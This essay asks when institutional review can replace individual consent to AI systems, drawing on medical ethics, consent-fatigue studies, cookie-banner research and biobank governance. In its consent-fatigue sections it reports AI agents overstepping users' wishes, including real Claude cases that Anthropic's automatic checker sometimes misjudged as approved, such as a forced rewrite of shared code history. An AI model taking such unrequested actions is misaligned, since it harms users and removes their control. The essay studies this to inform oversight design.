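# When institutional vetting should replace individual consent to AI systems

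## What consent does and what institutional vetting does

Informed consent is permission that a capable person gives voluntarily, understanding the information that matters to the choice. It is now central to medical ethics, but physicians in the Hippocratic tradition learned to "conceal most things from the patient". It became widely accepted only in the twentieth century that patients should have the final say over their own care and that researchers may not experiment on people who have not agreed.

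Institutional vetting is review by an organisation that decides whether, and on what conditions, other people will encounter a product or system. Drug regulators vet medicines, ethics boards vet experiments, and hospitals vet the machines they buy. AI has brought vetting into competition with individual consent, because people now meet more AI systems than they can judge one by one, while an organisation with specialists and test data might judge each system once for everybody. The question is when the organisation's judgement may replace the individual's.

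Plato thought it obvious that sick people should go to a physician and do as the physician orders. The modern rule of individual consent is odder than it looks, because it gives one non-expert a veto over any number of experts. Anyone who wants to replace that veto with institutional vetting needs to know its purpose.

Three examples cover most of the relevant situations. In the first, a hospital runs software in its electronic records that warns staff when a patient looks likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software monitors every patient, and neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out. In the second, a clinic offers a chatbot that screens people for depression before they book a therapy appointment. In the third, someone downloads a companion app that chats as a friend or partner would, with no doctor or hospital between the user and the company.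 *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) compares the sepsis alert with the depression chatbot to make a point about hospitals. The companion app extends the problem beyond medicine.

### Consent as a power

Consent separates a gift from a theft and a football tackle from a battery. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared it to magic because a person can, by a mere act of will, make permissible what would otherwise have wronged her. Philosophers call this ability a normative power, and it has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, illustrates the worry about hypothetical consent with an athlete who does not get the medal just because she would have won under other conditions, and in the same way, someone who would have consented has not consented. So a reviewer who predicted perfectly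 what everybody would agree to would still not have obtained anyone's consent, and would have to justify the decision in some other way.

Consent also applies to a particular act under a particular description, so a patient who agrees to a blood test has not agreed to a drug trial. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) traces much of the difficulty with consent to AI to this specificity. Ordinary consent covers a specific purpose with roughly foreseeable results, and the person can withdraw it. Those limits are hard to maintain when a generative system passes through many companies and stages of development.

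For consent to work, the person must be informed, act voluntarily and have the capacity to decide. People disagree about whether being informed requires understanding the information or only being told it. Volunteers in clinical trials often do not understand that they might receive a placebo, even after a plain explanation. The law has also used different tests of what a doctor must disclose: what professionals usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what the particular patient would want to know.

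Consent is not voluntary if it is coerced, roughly by a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless she agrees. It is less clear whether a lack of good alternatives also makes consent involuntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a rich patient whose only hope is a drug with nasty side effects surely can consent to taking it. Capacity is the ability to make the decision in question. If a patient lacks it, an earlier written directive or a proxy's decision takes the place of her consent.

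### Gating, delegation and substitution

"Vetting" covers three different arrangements. In gating, the reviewer decides which options people may be offered, and people still choose among them. A medicines regulator, for example, licenses a drug, but the patient can refuse it. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) formalizes something close to this, which it calls collective consent. The group strikes out the options it finds indefensible instead of picking a winner, and it may strike out all of them or none. The paper allows readers to substitute "approval" for "consent", and approval is the better word, because a person can accept an option being on the list without agreeing to have it used on her.

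Delegation is a person's own decision to let a named reviewer choose on their behalf. In an example from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob then controls what Andrea can drink tonight, on her instructions. How much a person can delegate, and for how long, is a question about waivers and broad consent.

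Under substitution, a reviewer decides whether an AI system may be used, without asking the individuals it affects. Institutions already make many decisions this way. Governments change traffic rules without asking each driver to consent, and hospitals do not ask patients how to sterilise an operating theatre. Automatic electrocardiogram readers affect treatment, yet doctors do not usually discuss them with patients, as Michelle Mello and colleagues observe in Stanford Law School's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025).

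Consent cannot make up for bad vetting, although good vetting might sometimes make consent unnecessary. Spector-Bagdady and London argue that a doctor who has reason to think a tool is faulty cannot make its use acceptable by asking the patient to agree to it. On their view, a health system must establish that a tool is safe, effective and fair before it considers whom to ask for consent.

Organisations can also give notice or offer an opt-out instead of seeking consent. Notice means telling people that an AI system is in use without asking their permission. With an opt-out, the system runs unless the person declines it, whereas consent requires the person to agree first. Kusterbeck reports a framework for clinical AI that sorts tools into those that call for formal consent, those that call only for notice and those that call for neither.

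Some people describe an opt-out as "presumed consent", for instance where the law lets surgeons take organs from the dead unless they objected while alive. Critics call this a fiction, and they have a point. Silence counts as agreement where a convention makes it so, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out an arm, but failing to register an objection is no such signal. Defaults also influence what people do. When employers enrol staff in a pension plan automatically and let them leave, savings rates go up, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives as a standard example of a nudge. That effect may be a good reason to use the default, but it also gives us reason to doubt that everybody who stayed in made a decision.

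Signed forms can mislead in the same way. Spector-Bagdady and London describe "front-door consent", the bundle of permissions that a patient signs on arrival at a clinic. Patients who refuse to sign must go without care there. Patients rarely read or understand the forms, which in practice give them notice rather than obtain their consent.

### Which reasons for consent a reviewer can serve

Ethicists have offered seven main reasons for requiring consent, and they come apart once a competent and honest reviewer is available.

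Protection is the function of consent that institutions can most easily take over. Consent protects patients from careless doctors and research subjects from ambitious investigators. The usual defence of it, borrowed from John Stuart Mill, is that people know their own good best and care about it most, but the first claim is often false for technical risks. In a study of anonymised health records, the main danger is a data breach, and few patients could assess a hospital's security. Better law and engineering would protect them more than asking for their consent.

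A panel of reviewers can also be more accurate than a single reviewer. If five experts judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time; with eleven experts it is about 92 per cent. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which assumes that reviewers are independent. They lose that independence if they all rely on the same vendor's data. The theorem also assumes that the question has one right answer for everybody. Some choices are preference-sensitive, meaning that the right answer depends on the values or circumstances of the person affected. For example, adding more doctors to a panel does not help a Jehovah's Witness whose faith forbids blood transfusions decide whether to accept one.

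A reviewer can also do much to prevent abuse such as assault, deceit, coercion and exploitation. An inspector, unlike a patient on a trolley, can audit and punish. The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill have argued that deterring abuse does not require each patient to understand every risk, only that anyone who suspects abuse can easily get the facts. Still, a reviewer is seldom in the room, and a patient's refusal takes effect immediately. Consent also does more than guard against abuse. A doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if nobody has deceived the patient.

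Whether a reviewer could protect trust as well as individual consent does is an empirical question. Eyal (2012), in *Using informed consent to save trust*, reconstructs the argument that consent rules are justified because they protect trust. People must trust medicine if they are to seek advice, follow it and join studies, so it is usually wrong to endanger that trust, as coercion and deception do. If this were the only reason for requiring consent, any reviewer who kept the public's confidence could replace it, but Eyal doubts that it is. If a nurse secretly gives a patient a beneficial drug the patient has refused, and leaves no trace, trust survives, yet most people still think the nurse did wrong. A shoddy review that never comes to light also leaves trust intact and is still wrong, so public confidence in a reviewer is poor evidence that its reviews are good.

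Consent can even lower trust, since it is not reassuring to hear a doctor say "Don't trust me: you decide!" But where institutions have forfeited people's trust, a visible right to refuse may persuade people to use them. Eyal's example is African Americans' distrust of medicine, rooted in slavery and in the Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated. A review board that replaced the right to refuse with its own judgement would depend on trust that these patients don't have.

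Autonomy has been the dominant rationale for consent since the 1970s. Enoch divides it into non-alienation, which is living in line with one's own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last say. Giving blood to an unconscious Christian Scientist, whose faith rejects medical treatment, violates non-alienation. Giving it to an unconscious patient who would have refused out of an anxiety she does not identify with is much less troubling. Enoch illustrates sovereignty with a father who asks for the salt at dinner and a daughter who won't pass it because she is worried about his health. None of his deep commitments depend on salt, but she denies him the last say over his own dinner.

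A reviewer who knows the people concerned can serve non-alienation up to a point, by keeping out systems that conflict with what they care about. This works less well as the population grows and becomes more varied, and Enoch is wary of letting the state diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. A reviewer cannot serve sovereignty in the same way, because being right does not entitle someone to decide for another person, and the daughter may well be right about the salt. A reviewer can safely supply facts, since Brown argues in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* that depending on experts is not in itself a threat to autonomy. Sovereignty also has limits. A patient who refuses to wait in line has no right to the next available organ, however autonomous the refusal. Much therefore depends on which features of a hospital fall outside a patient's sovereignty, like the queue,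 and which fall within it, like the salt.

Personal integrity concerns people's special relation to their bodies. As the philosopher Gerald Dworkin put it, a client whose architect ignores him can move house, but "I cannot move from my body." Some intrusions are worse than others. Touching a stranger's cheek is worse than touching his shoes, and an intimate examination is a greater intrusion than either. A reviewer cannot make an unwelcome intrusion welcome, but it can separate the slight ones from the grave ones and leave decisions about the grave ones to the individual. Software that reads a chart touches nobody, but it is less clear what to say about software that people confide in.

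Non-domination is harder for vetting to secure. It means not living under another's arbitrary power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a kind slave-owner who mostly leaves the slaves alone. They are better off than slaves with harsher owners, but they still live under their owner's arbitrary power. A reviewer that answers to nobody has the same kind of power even if all its verdicts are excellent, so competence and goodwill don't solve the problem. Control over the reviewer might help, whether through effective rules that everyone knows or by the people affected. Even that may not be enough to replace consent, since doctors who are closely supervised and could not mistreat patients with impunity still have to ask for their consent.

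Self-ownership is the reason for requiring consent that institutional vetting is least able to replace. If, as John Locke wrote, "every Man has a Property in his own Person", then only that person, or someone they have delegated, can give permission, even if an institution has found the AI system harmless. The theory has serious gaps, however. It does not explain why patients are owed an explanation before they agree, since property owners seldom are. Nor does it explain why unwanted touching is worse on more sensitive parts of the body, since trespass does not usually get worse with the sensitivity of the spot. "Self-ownership" may just restate what it is meant to explain, that the individual has the final word. It is also uncertain how far the property extends, and whether a program that scans a hospital's own records intrudes on it.

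Consent is required for several reasons, so the need for it varies widely. Nobody expects a detailed explanation before a routine blood test, but almost everybody thinks it wrong to force risky surgery on a patient of sound mind who refuses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consent, the need grows with the risk and impact of an intervention, with how value-laden and private it is, and with how conflicted and unsupervised the practitioner is. Institutional vetting can reduce the risk and put the practitioner under supervision, but it cannot settle a question of values or make a matter less private. Replacing consent with vetting meets the most resistance where values or privacy are at stake.

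### Soft and hard paternalism

The most common complaint against reviewers who decide for others is that they are paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on paternalism defines it as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will be good for them. Much vetting doesn't meet this definition. People who delegate a decision to reviewers have consented, and a rule that exists to protect bystanders isn't meant to benefit the person it restricts. But a ban on selling a product is paternalistic if it is meant to protect willing buyers, even though it directly restricts the seller.

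Soft paternalism permits interference only to protect people from choices that are uninformed or not really voluntary. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) likewise defines it by whether the person's choice was substantially voluntary. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge, who shares no language with the people trying to warn him. They may hold him back until they know that he understands the danger. If he understands and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist lets him. The hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even though he has chosen freely and with full knowledge.

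Soft paternalism can justify stopping a man from crossing a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, but it is harder to apply to institutional vetting, which sets one rule for everyone. Few people understand the AI systems they use, yet an organisation that blocks a system also restricts those who do know the danger, and towards them the ban is hard paternalism. Banning a companion app, for example, would stop both the user who believes the program loves him and the user who knows what it is and likes talking to it.

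## Consent fatigue: does asking too often defeat the purpose of asking?

A rule that blocks an AI system for everyone is hardest on the people who would have chosen the system knowingly. Supporters of institutional vetting can answer that such people hardly exist, because requests for consent now arrive faster than anyone can consider them. Consent fatigue is the decline in attention to these requests, or in willingness to answer them, as they multiply. The argument that fatigue should put reviewers in charge has four steps:

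1. People receive more requests for consent than they have attention for.
2. Agreement without attention does not authorise anything.
3. A reviewer can give each system the attention that individuals cannot.
4. So the reviewer should decide.

### How little people read

Suppose someone uses fifteen AI services, each with terms that take twenty minutes to read, and each company revises its terms four times a year. Reading every version takes 15 × 20 × 4 = 1,200 minutes, or twenty hours a year. These figures are illustrative but not extravagant. One study, which adapted LinkedIn's documents for an invented social network, estimated that the terms of service would take about sixteen minutes to read and the privacy policy about half an hour. Reading every version of both documents would take about 46 hours a year.

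Twenty hours a year is only 23 minutes a week, so most people could find the time to read the terms. They don't, because reading would not let them change the terms, only accept or reject them. The requests therefore exceed the attention, rather than the time, that people can sensibly give them. US privacy law nonetheless relies on people doing this work. The legal scholar Daniel Solove calls this approach "privacy self-management", a term that *Can AI be Consentful?* borrows.

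Writers on biobanks, which store tissue samples for research, used "consent fatigue" to describe people who stop agreeing when researchers ask too often. Online, frequent requests have the opposite effect. In *Informed consent and routinisation* (2013), Ploug and Holm call consent routinised when someone gives or refuses it as "an unreflective, habitual act", and they expect repeated requests to make people more likely to agree. They surveyed 1,372 internet users in Denmark, recruited mainly through Facebook. Sixty per cent said they did not read the conditions of use for at least two of six common kinds of service, such as webmail, online banking and shopping. Between 40 per cent of non-readers (for health sites) and 72 per cent (for installing software) said this was because such documents come too often or are all the same.

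The sample was young and not representative, and people like to appear responsible, so the true share of non-readers was probably higher. The same seems true of health information. Most users of Sundhed.dk, Denmark's health portal, did not fully read the information before using the site, according to *Routinisation of informed consent in online health care systems* (2015).

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) measured behaviour rather than relying on self-reports. When 543 undergraduates were invited to join NameDrop, an invented social network, 74 per cent accepted its privacy policy without opening it. All of them were shown the terms of service, but half spent fourteen seconds or less on that page, and 98 per cent missed clauses that let the company share their data with the US National Security Agency and demanded their first-born child as payment. *Older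 Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) describes a repeat with 500 people aged fifty and over, in which 83 per cent accepted terms that asked for a kidney or another "redundant organ". The participants in the repeat thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and knew they could delete the account afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than real customers. Both experiments are also about ten years old.

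These results show that people don't read terms, but not that fatigue is the reason. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites in 2007, before cookie banners were common, and found that fewer than 0.2 per cent opened the terms. If people skip terms because they are long and non-negotiable, they would skip them even if they saw only one set a year.

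Cookie banners, the pop-ups in which websites ask to store tracking files, are a better test because people meet them constantly. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users, in which 76 per cent found the banners annoying and 33 per cent said they customised their choices. It also cites a 2023 study of visitors' behaviour, in which 0.4 per cent opened the detailed settings and 68 per cent ignored or closed the banner. The two studies covered different people, but the gap between 33 and 0.4 per cent is very large. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) repeats a warning that laboratory participants are already used to clicking "accept", which makes it hard to tell what a particular design adds.

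The clearest evidence that repetition itself reduces attention comes from AI agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. High approval rates prove little on their own, since most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, swapped one prompt for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts.

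That drop is what consent fatigue predicts, but Anthropic published the numbers to defend a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. Five testers in six approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure.

Other users turn off permission prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handled files, and in 80 of them the user had approved everything automatically. Some did so because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

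### Whether inattentive agreement counts

Ploug and Holm argue that a request for consent protects autonomy by giving people space to reflect, and that people stop reflecting when requests become routine. If they are right, most agreements to online terms authorise nothing. That would be surprising, because we usually hold people to agreements they had a fair chance to read, even if they didn't read them. For example, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it still owes the rent.

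The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that people have little to complain of when they are harmed after passing up a good opportunity to avoid the harm. In his example, a city has to move hazardous waste, so it fences off the site and warns everyone to stay away. A resident who hears the warning but goes to look out of curiosity has little to complain of if the dust harms him. By the same reasoning, a company has done its part when it makes its terms easy to find and understand and leaves people free to refuse.

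People can also have sensible reasons for not reading. Some of Ploug and Holm's respondents had already had good experiences with the provider, had a recommendation from others, or thought little could go wrong. For social networks, 24 per cent gave only such reasons. Ploug and Holm accept that these people may have thought about whether to use the service even though they skipped the document.

This reply holds where the opportunity was fair, but often it was not. Nobody thinks NameDrop could have enforced its claim to the kidneys. An unread agreement covers roughly what a reasonable person would expect to find in it, and a company that hides something worse in the text has not obtained permission for it. In ProMarket, Obar partly blames service providers, whose "clickwrap" buttons let people agree without opening the terms. Bećirović and colleagues cite a study in which 86 per cent of the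 leading German websites that offered a "reject" option used visual cues to steer visitors towards accepting. Their own work on 200 websites suggests that language is easier to fix. They lowered the banners' reading level from that of a college graduate to that of a seventh-grader, aged about twelve, though plain language could not supply information that a banner had left out.

The number of requests can also make an opportunity to review terms unfair. Fifteen companies may each give people a reasonable chance to read their terms, but reading them all could take twenty hours, which hardly anyone will spend. No single company is at fault for that total, so a regulator is better placed to deal with it than any of them.

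How much attention consent requires also depends on the stakes. The chance to read an explanation is not enough before surgery, but a music service may reasonably assume that its customers know roughly what they are signing up for. An inattentive agreement can therefore count as permission when the stakes are modest, the terms contain no nasty surprises and saying no is easy. A refusal needs no attention, because someone who clicks "reject" out of habit has still not given permission.

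### Who may decide when the agreement fails

If an agreement fails because the company buried a clause or pestered people until they gave in, the company has no permission, but it doesn't follow that somebody else may grant it. If a man signs away his house while half asleep, a lawyer doesn't gain the right to sign it away for him. Likewise, reviewers can't consent on behalf of users just because those users are tired of being asked.

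Still, the reviewer can pay much more attention than individual users can. It has to read the fifteen sets of terms only once, and it can test a system as well as read about it. Software can also review without fatigue. Auto mode, the automatic checker that Anthropic built to replace most permission prompts, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not fall as sessions got longer.

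The checker did less well in an earlier test. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee wanted, and the checker let 17 per cent of them through. In most of the misses the company examined, the checker's extra attention had helped it recognise the danger, but it wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the checker treated this as approval to force a rewrite of the project's shared history.

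### Asking less, or letting software answer

Even if individuals cannot keep up, asking them less often is one way to reduce the burden and still leave the choice with them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new cookie rules, partly "to limit consent fatigue", as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Websites would have had to let visitors refuse with a single click, wait six months before asking again for the same purpose, and obey a browser signal that let people state their preference once.

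The member states agreed on their own version on 21 October 2026. It keeps the one-click refusal, shortens the wait before sites can ask again to four months and removes the browser signal. It also lists six purposes for which sites need no consent, such as measuring advertisements that match only the page on screen (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The rules are not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably settle its position in February 2027 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). Member states would have two years from the law's entry into force to adopt the cookie rules.

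Asking better questions may matter more than asking fewer. Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of Claude's proposed plans. Plans may simply give people more to disagree with, but the contrast at least suggests that people pay attention when a question is worth answering. The research on cookie banners reviewed in *Nobody should control the end user* (2025) suggests the same. Permission prompts can also be about the wrong thing. Several software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given and still did more than the practitioners expected. A prompt about where an agent may act would not have caught this.

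Protective defaults work differently, because the system takes the cautious option until the person chooses otherwise. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) tested cookie requests with "Do Not Agree" already selected. Anyone who clicks through such a request without looking permits nothing, which is the right outcome if inattentive agreement does not authorise anything. The drawback is that some people who would have said yes never get round to it. That hardly matters for advertising cookies, but it would matter more for a tool that could help them.

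The remaining option is software that answers consent requests on the user's behalf. The browser signal was a simple version, and IAPP's *Can we solve the cookie banner problem in the EU?* cites California and Colorado as precedents. Max Schrems of the privacy group noyb blames lobbying by the tracking industry for the member states' opposition. If he is right, their opposition is weak evidence against this approach, and the same industry would presumably lobby any reviewer that took over the decision.

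For AI agents the results are less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of eighteen actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, and a second had a model review the actions for them. The rest wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

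Having people write their own rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but it did not reliably save time once Yan counted setup time. People who wrote rules also blocked only about 40 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with about 60 per cent for people who approved each action and 54 per cent for the automatic reviewer. They blocked fewer because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when the agent asked.

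This experiment gives some evidence against both the fatigue argument and its simplest remedy, asking less often. People who faced eighteen plainly worded decisions did about as well as the automatic reviewer and far better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks were very different. People who got fewer prompts were not more careful with the ones that remained, perhaps because they assumed that their rules were already protecting them. The popularity of "ask" also suggests that people want to make the final decision even when they make it badly, and on Enoch's account of sovereignty, that wish counts for something regardless.

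*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than trust, so software that learns from a user's past approvals might reproduce the inattention it was meant to cure. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that in commercial agents, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer over which users have little or no control.

### What fatigue justifies

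If people's attention is scarce, institutions should ask for it sparingly. This replaces some individual consent, since someone else then decides each question that a regulator or hospital stops asking. But how tired people are doesn't determine which questions to drop. Imagine a hospital that asks an exhausted patient ten questions about minor matters, such as which laboratory should process her blood sample, and one about whether to resuscitate her if her heart stops. She is equally tired for all eleven, but the hospital should drop only the ten, because little depends on them and patients hardly differ about them, while the right answer about resuscitation depends heavily on her own preferences. Her fatigue is a reason to ask about resuscitation first or to wait until morning.

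When a law cuts several kinds of consent request at once, consent fatigue may not justify every cut. The text that the EU's member states agreed in October would also confirm that companies may process personal data to develop AI without consent, on the ground of a "legitimate interest", subject to safeguards and a right to object. Cornelißen notes that AI companies often rely on this ground already. People can hardly be tired of requests they rarely receive, so consent fatigue is not a good argument for this rule, though there may be others.

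When an agent makes hundreds of decisions in a session, some of them consequential, even well-timed questions cannot cover them all, and a user who cannot keep up may sensibly leave most of them to a checker. Medical research has comparable arrangements. Under broad consent, people agree to a whole class of studies, and under meta-consent, they choose in advance how researchers should ask them. A user who turns the checker on has delegated those decisions, but it is less clear whether a user who never touched the setting has. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, so many users now have a checker they did not choose, although they can switch it off.

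## Agreeing in advance to let a reviewer decide

Long before AI agents existed, medical researchers were dealing with people who agree once and leave later decisions to someone else. Stored blood is the hard case, because a donor gives a sample today and a scientist may want it in ten years for a study nobody had thought of when the donor signed. Asking every donor about every study is expensive, wears donors out and misses those who have died or moved. Research ethics has developed several ways of handing some or all of these decisions to reviewers.

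### Consent to studies nobody has planned yet

US federal regulations have allowed broad consent to future research since 2018, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so someone who gives blood in one trial may agree to its use in any later one. Somebody else, usually a committee, then decides which scientists get the blood.

Hofmann (2024), in *From consent to authorization*, grants that broad consent is flexible and saves work, but denies that it is really consent, because consent requires understanding and nobody can understand a study that doesn't exist yet. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015), in *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, suggest reading it instead as agreement to a system for choosing studies. That system exists when the donor signs, and the donor can find out who runs it, which uses it rules out and how to withdraw. On this reading, a biobank that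 dissolves its committee or sells its samples to a company with other rules no longer has its donors' agreement and should ask them again.

Dynamic consent keeps donors involved, usually through a website or app where they can change their choices as new studies come up. Under meta-consent, which Ploug and Holm proposed, one donor might give broad consent for everything and another might ask to hear about each genetic study. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups in which patients differed in this way. One participant "could not care less" about being asked before AI analysed their data. Others thought one broad consent would do, or wanted a say only in particular uses, and some wanted to consent every time. This suggests that no single default will suit everybody, though focus groups can't show how common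 each view is. Hofmann notes that both schemes are cumbersome. Donors who choose "ask me every time" also bring back the flood of requests.

The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason proposed dropping the word "consent" for research on health databases and asking people for a written authorization. They would learn who may see their data, how the database protects their privacy, what other records researchers may link to it and how somebody regulates the research. They would then receive regular news and could withdraw from particular projects at any time. Hofmann and colleagues extended the idea to biobanks as "conditioned authorization", which specifies five things:

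1. the legal and moral status of the material, including who owns it, who may use it and who profits
2. the possible risks and benefits, including whether anyone could identify the donor
3. how researchers may link the material to other sources of information, and who is responsible for that
4. the conditions for starting new research, such as approval by an ethics committee or by patients' representatives
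5. what happens if somebody breaks the terms, including compensation.

Hofmann prefers the new name because it doesn't imply that donors understand more than they do. The change is small, since Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's standard account of informed consent already defines it as a kind of authorization, and a new name can't make a vague agreement binding. The list is more useful than the name, especially the item on broken terms, because someone who hands over a decision has little protection if the reviewer can misuse it without consequences. Hofmann also takes up a suggestion by Wiertz and Boldt that authorizations need less detail where data protection is strong and health institutions have earned trust. On this view, institutional vetting replaces some of the detail, but the donor still decides whether to take part.

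### When a committee waives consent

All these arrangements begin with a person agreeing to something. Under a waiver, however, an ethics committee (called an institutional review board in US law) allows researchers to go ahead without asking their subjects. A comparison of two widely used drugs is an easy case, because patients would have received one or the other anyway.

*Data Procurement and Consent*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, lists the five conditions for waiving consent under the Common Rule, the federal regulation on human research. The FDA, which regulates drugs and medical devices, including some AI software, adopted a similar rule in December 2023. To see how the conditions work, suppose a hospital has software that scans chest X-rays and moves the worrying ones to the front of the radiologist's queue. The hospital wants to know whether this gets sick patients treated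 sooner, so it plans to use the software in alternate weeks for a year. A radiologist will still read every image.

The research must involve no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risk people face in daily life or routine medical examinations. Here the software can change only how long patients wait. But moving one patient forward moves another back, and someone whose collapsed lung the software misses could wait longer than before. The committee would need to know how often the software misses serious conditions, and it should probably insist on a maximum wait. The risk would be much harder to call minimal if the software cleared normal-looking images without a radiologist.

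The research must also be impracticable without the waiver. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) explains that this is a stricter test than difficulty in getting consent. It expects a thorough justification from researchers who will collect new data, since they could usually ask for consent. The X-ray study has such a justification because all the patients share one queue, so a patient who refused would still move up or down it as the software sorted everybody else. A study of software that records consultations and drafts the doctor's notes would probably fail this test, because the doctor is already talking to the patient and can write the notes by hand if the patient says no.

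Researchers may use identifiable information only if they could not practicably do the study without it. The hospital needs identifiable records to match each X-ray to what later happened to the patient. After making the match, it doesn't need the names, and the software company doesn't need them at all.

The waiver must not adversely affect patients' rights and welfare. Patients have no right to set the order of a radiologist's queue, so in this study the waiver takes little from them. It might take more if the company kept the images to develop other products. To apply this condition, a committee needs a view about which decisions belong to the patient, and the regulation gives little guidance on that.

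Finally, patients must receive relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. The hospital could post the results in the X-ray department and write to anyone whose treatment the software delayed. Rahimzadeh and colleagues encourage researchers to find ways to tell patients about AI research even when a committee has waived consent, because patients may otherwise not realise that their data trained an AI system.

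The X-ray study would probably qualify, but another committee might disagree. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026) describes uncertainty and variation in how committees apply the criteria, especially in research at several sites. As a result, researchers may not use the waiver when it is warranted, or may use it when it isn't.

The Common Rule also bars committees from waiving consent to store or reuse a person's identifiable data or samples if that person was asked for broad consent and refused. This respects the person's choice, but it gives researchers who expect refusals a reason not to ask.

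Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady describe larger gaps in *Institutional Review Board Approval*. Much AI development relies on de-identified data, and studies of such data need no committee review. When a committee does review a study, under the Common Rule it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the results. A committee might therefore protect each patient in a study but overlook harm to a whole group, so it may not be a suitable reviewer for some AI systems.

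The rules also apply only to research. A hospital that buys the X-ray software and uses it for every patient without studying the results needs no waiver. Testing the software carefully therefore brings more oversight than just adopting it, at least from the ethics committee. This oddity predates AI, since consent procedures have long been more demanding for research than for equally intrusive treatment.

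Studies of public benefit programmes have a separate route to a waiver of consent. Diné College's *Waiver of Informed Consent* (2024) gives two conditions for it, neither of which is minimal risk. A state agency testing software for sorting benefit claims might use this route even if a mistake could cost someone a month's income, provided the committee found the risks reasonable.

### Emergency research

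Emergency medicine allows research without consent even when the risk is high. Doctors who want to compare treatments for cardiac arrest can't ask an unconscious patient, and they often can't reach the family in time. Without such trials, they would keep using treatments that nobody has properly tested.

US rules permit these studies only if the patient's life is in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the study offers the patient a prospect of benefit. Researchers must consult the community beforehand and publicise the study. They must also tell the patient or the family as soon as they can, and let either of them end the patient's participation.

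Some parts of consent still apply even here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that informed consent is a bundle of requirements, some of which apply when others don't. When it's impossible to ask permission in advance, it's almost always possible to explain afterwards. The exception could cover a trial of software that guides the resuscitation of unconscious patients, but not the use of software on awake patients just because the emergency department is too busy to ask them.

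### Can people hand over the right to decide?

Waivers and emergency trials depend on low risk or necessity, so they don't require anyone to have delegated a decision. Broad consent does, and it needs a defence of delegation itself. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress argue roughly as follows:

1. Informed consent is a patient's right, not a duty.
2. The right exists to serve the patient's autonomy.
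3. A patient who chooses to let somebody else decide is exercising autonomy.
4. So the right to decide includes the right to hand the decision over.

Many patients want to hand some decisions over. They may not want to hear about every option, or they may prefer to let the medical team or a village elder choose. It would be strange to force information on them in the name of their freedom. People also bind their future selves when they write advance directives about their care, and we usually count those as autonomous choices.

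The second premise is the weakest, because autonomy is not the only reason for requiring consent. If consent also prevents domination, a person can't simply give it up, because someone else's arbitrary power over her is still domination even if she agreed to it. This would explain why some rights are inalienable. Nobody can sell himself into slavery, citizens who leave legislation to representatives can't sign away their right to vote, and research subjects may leave a trial at any time, however firmly they agreed to stay.

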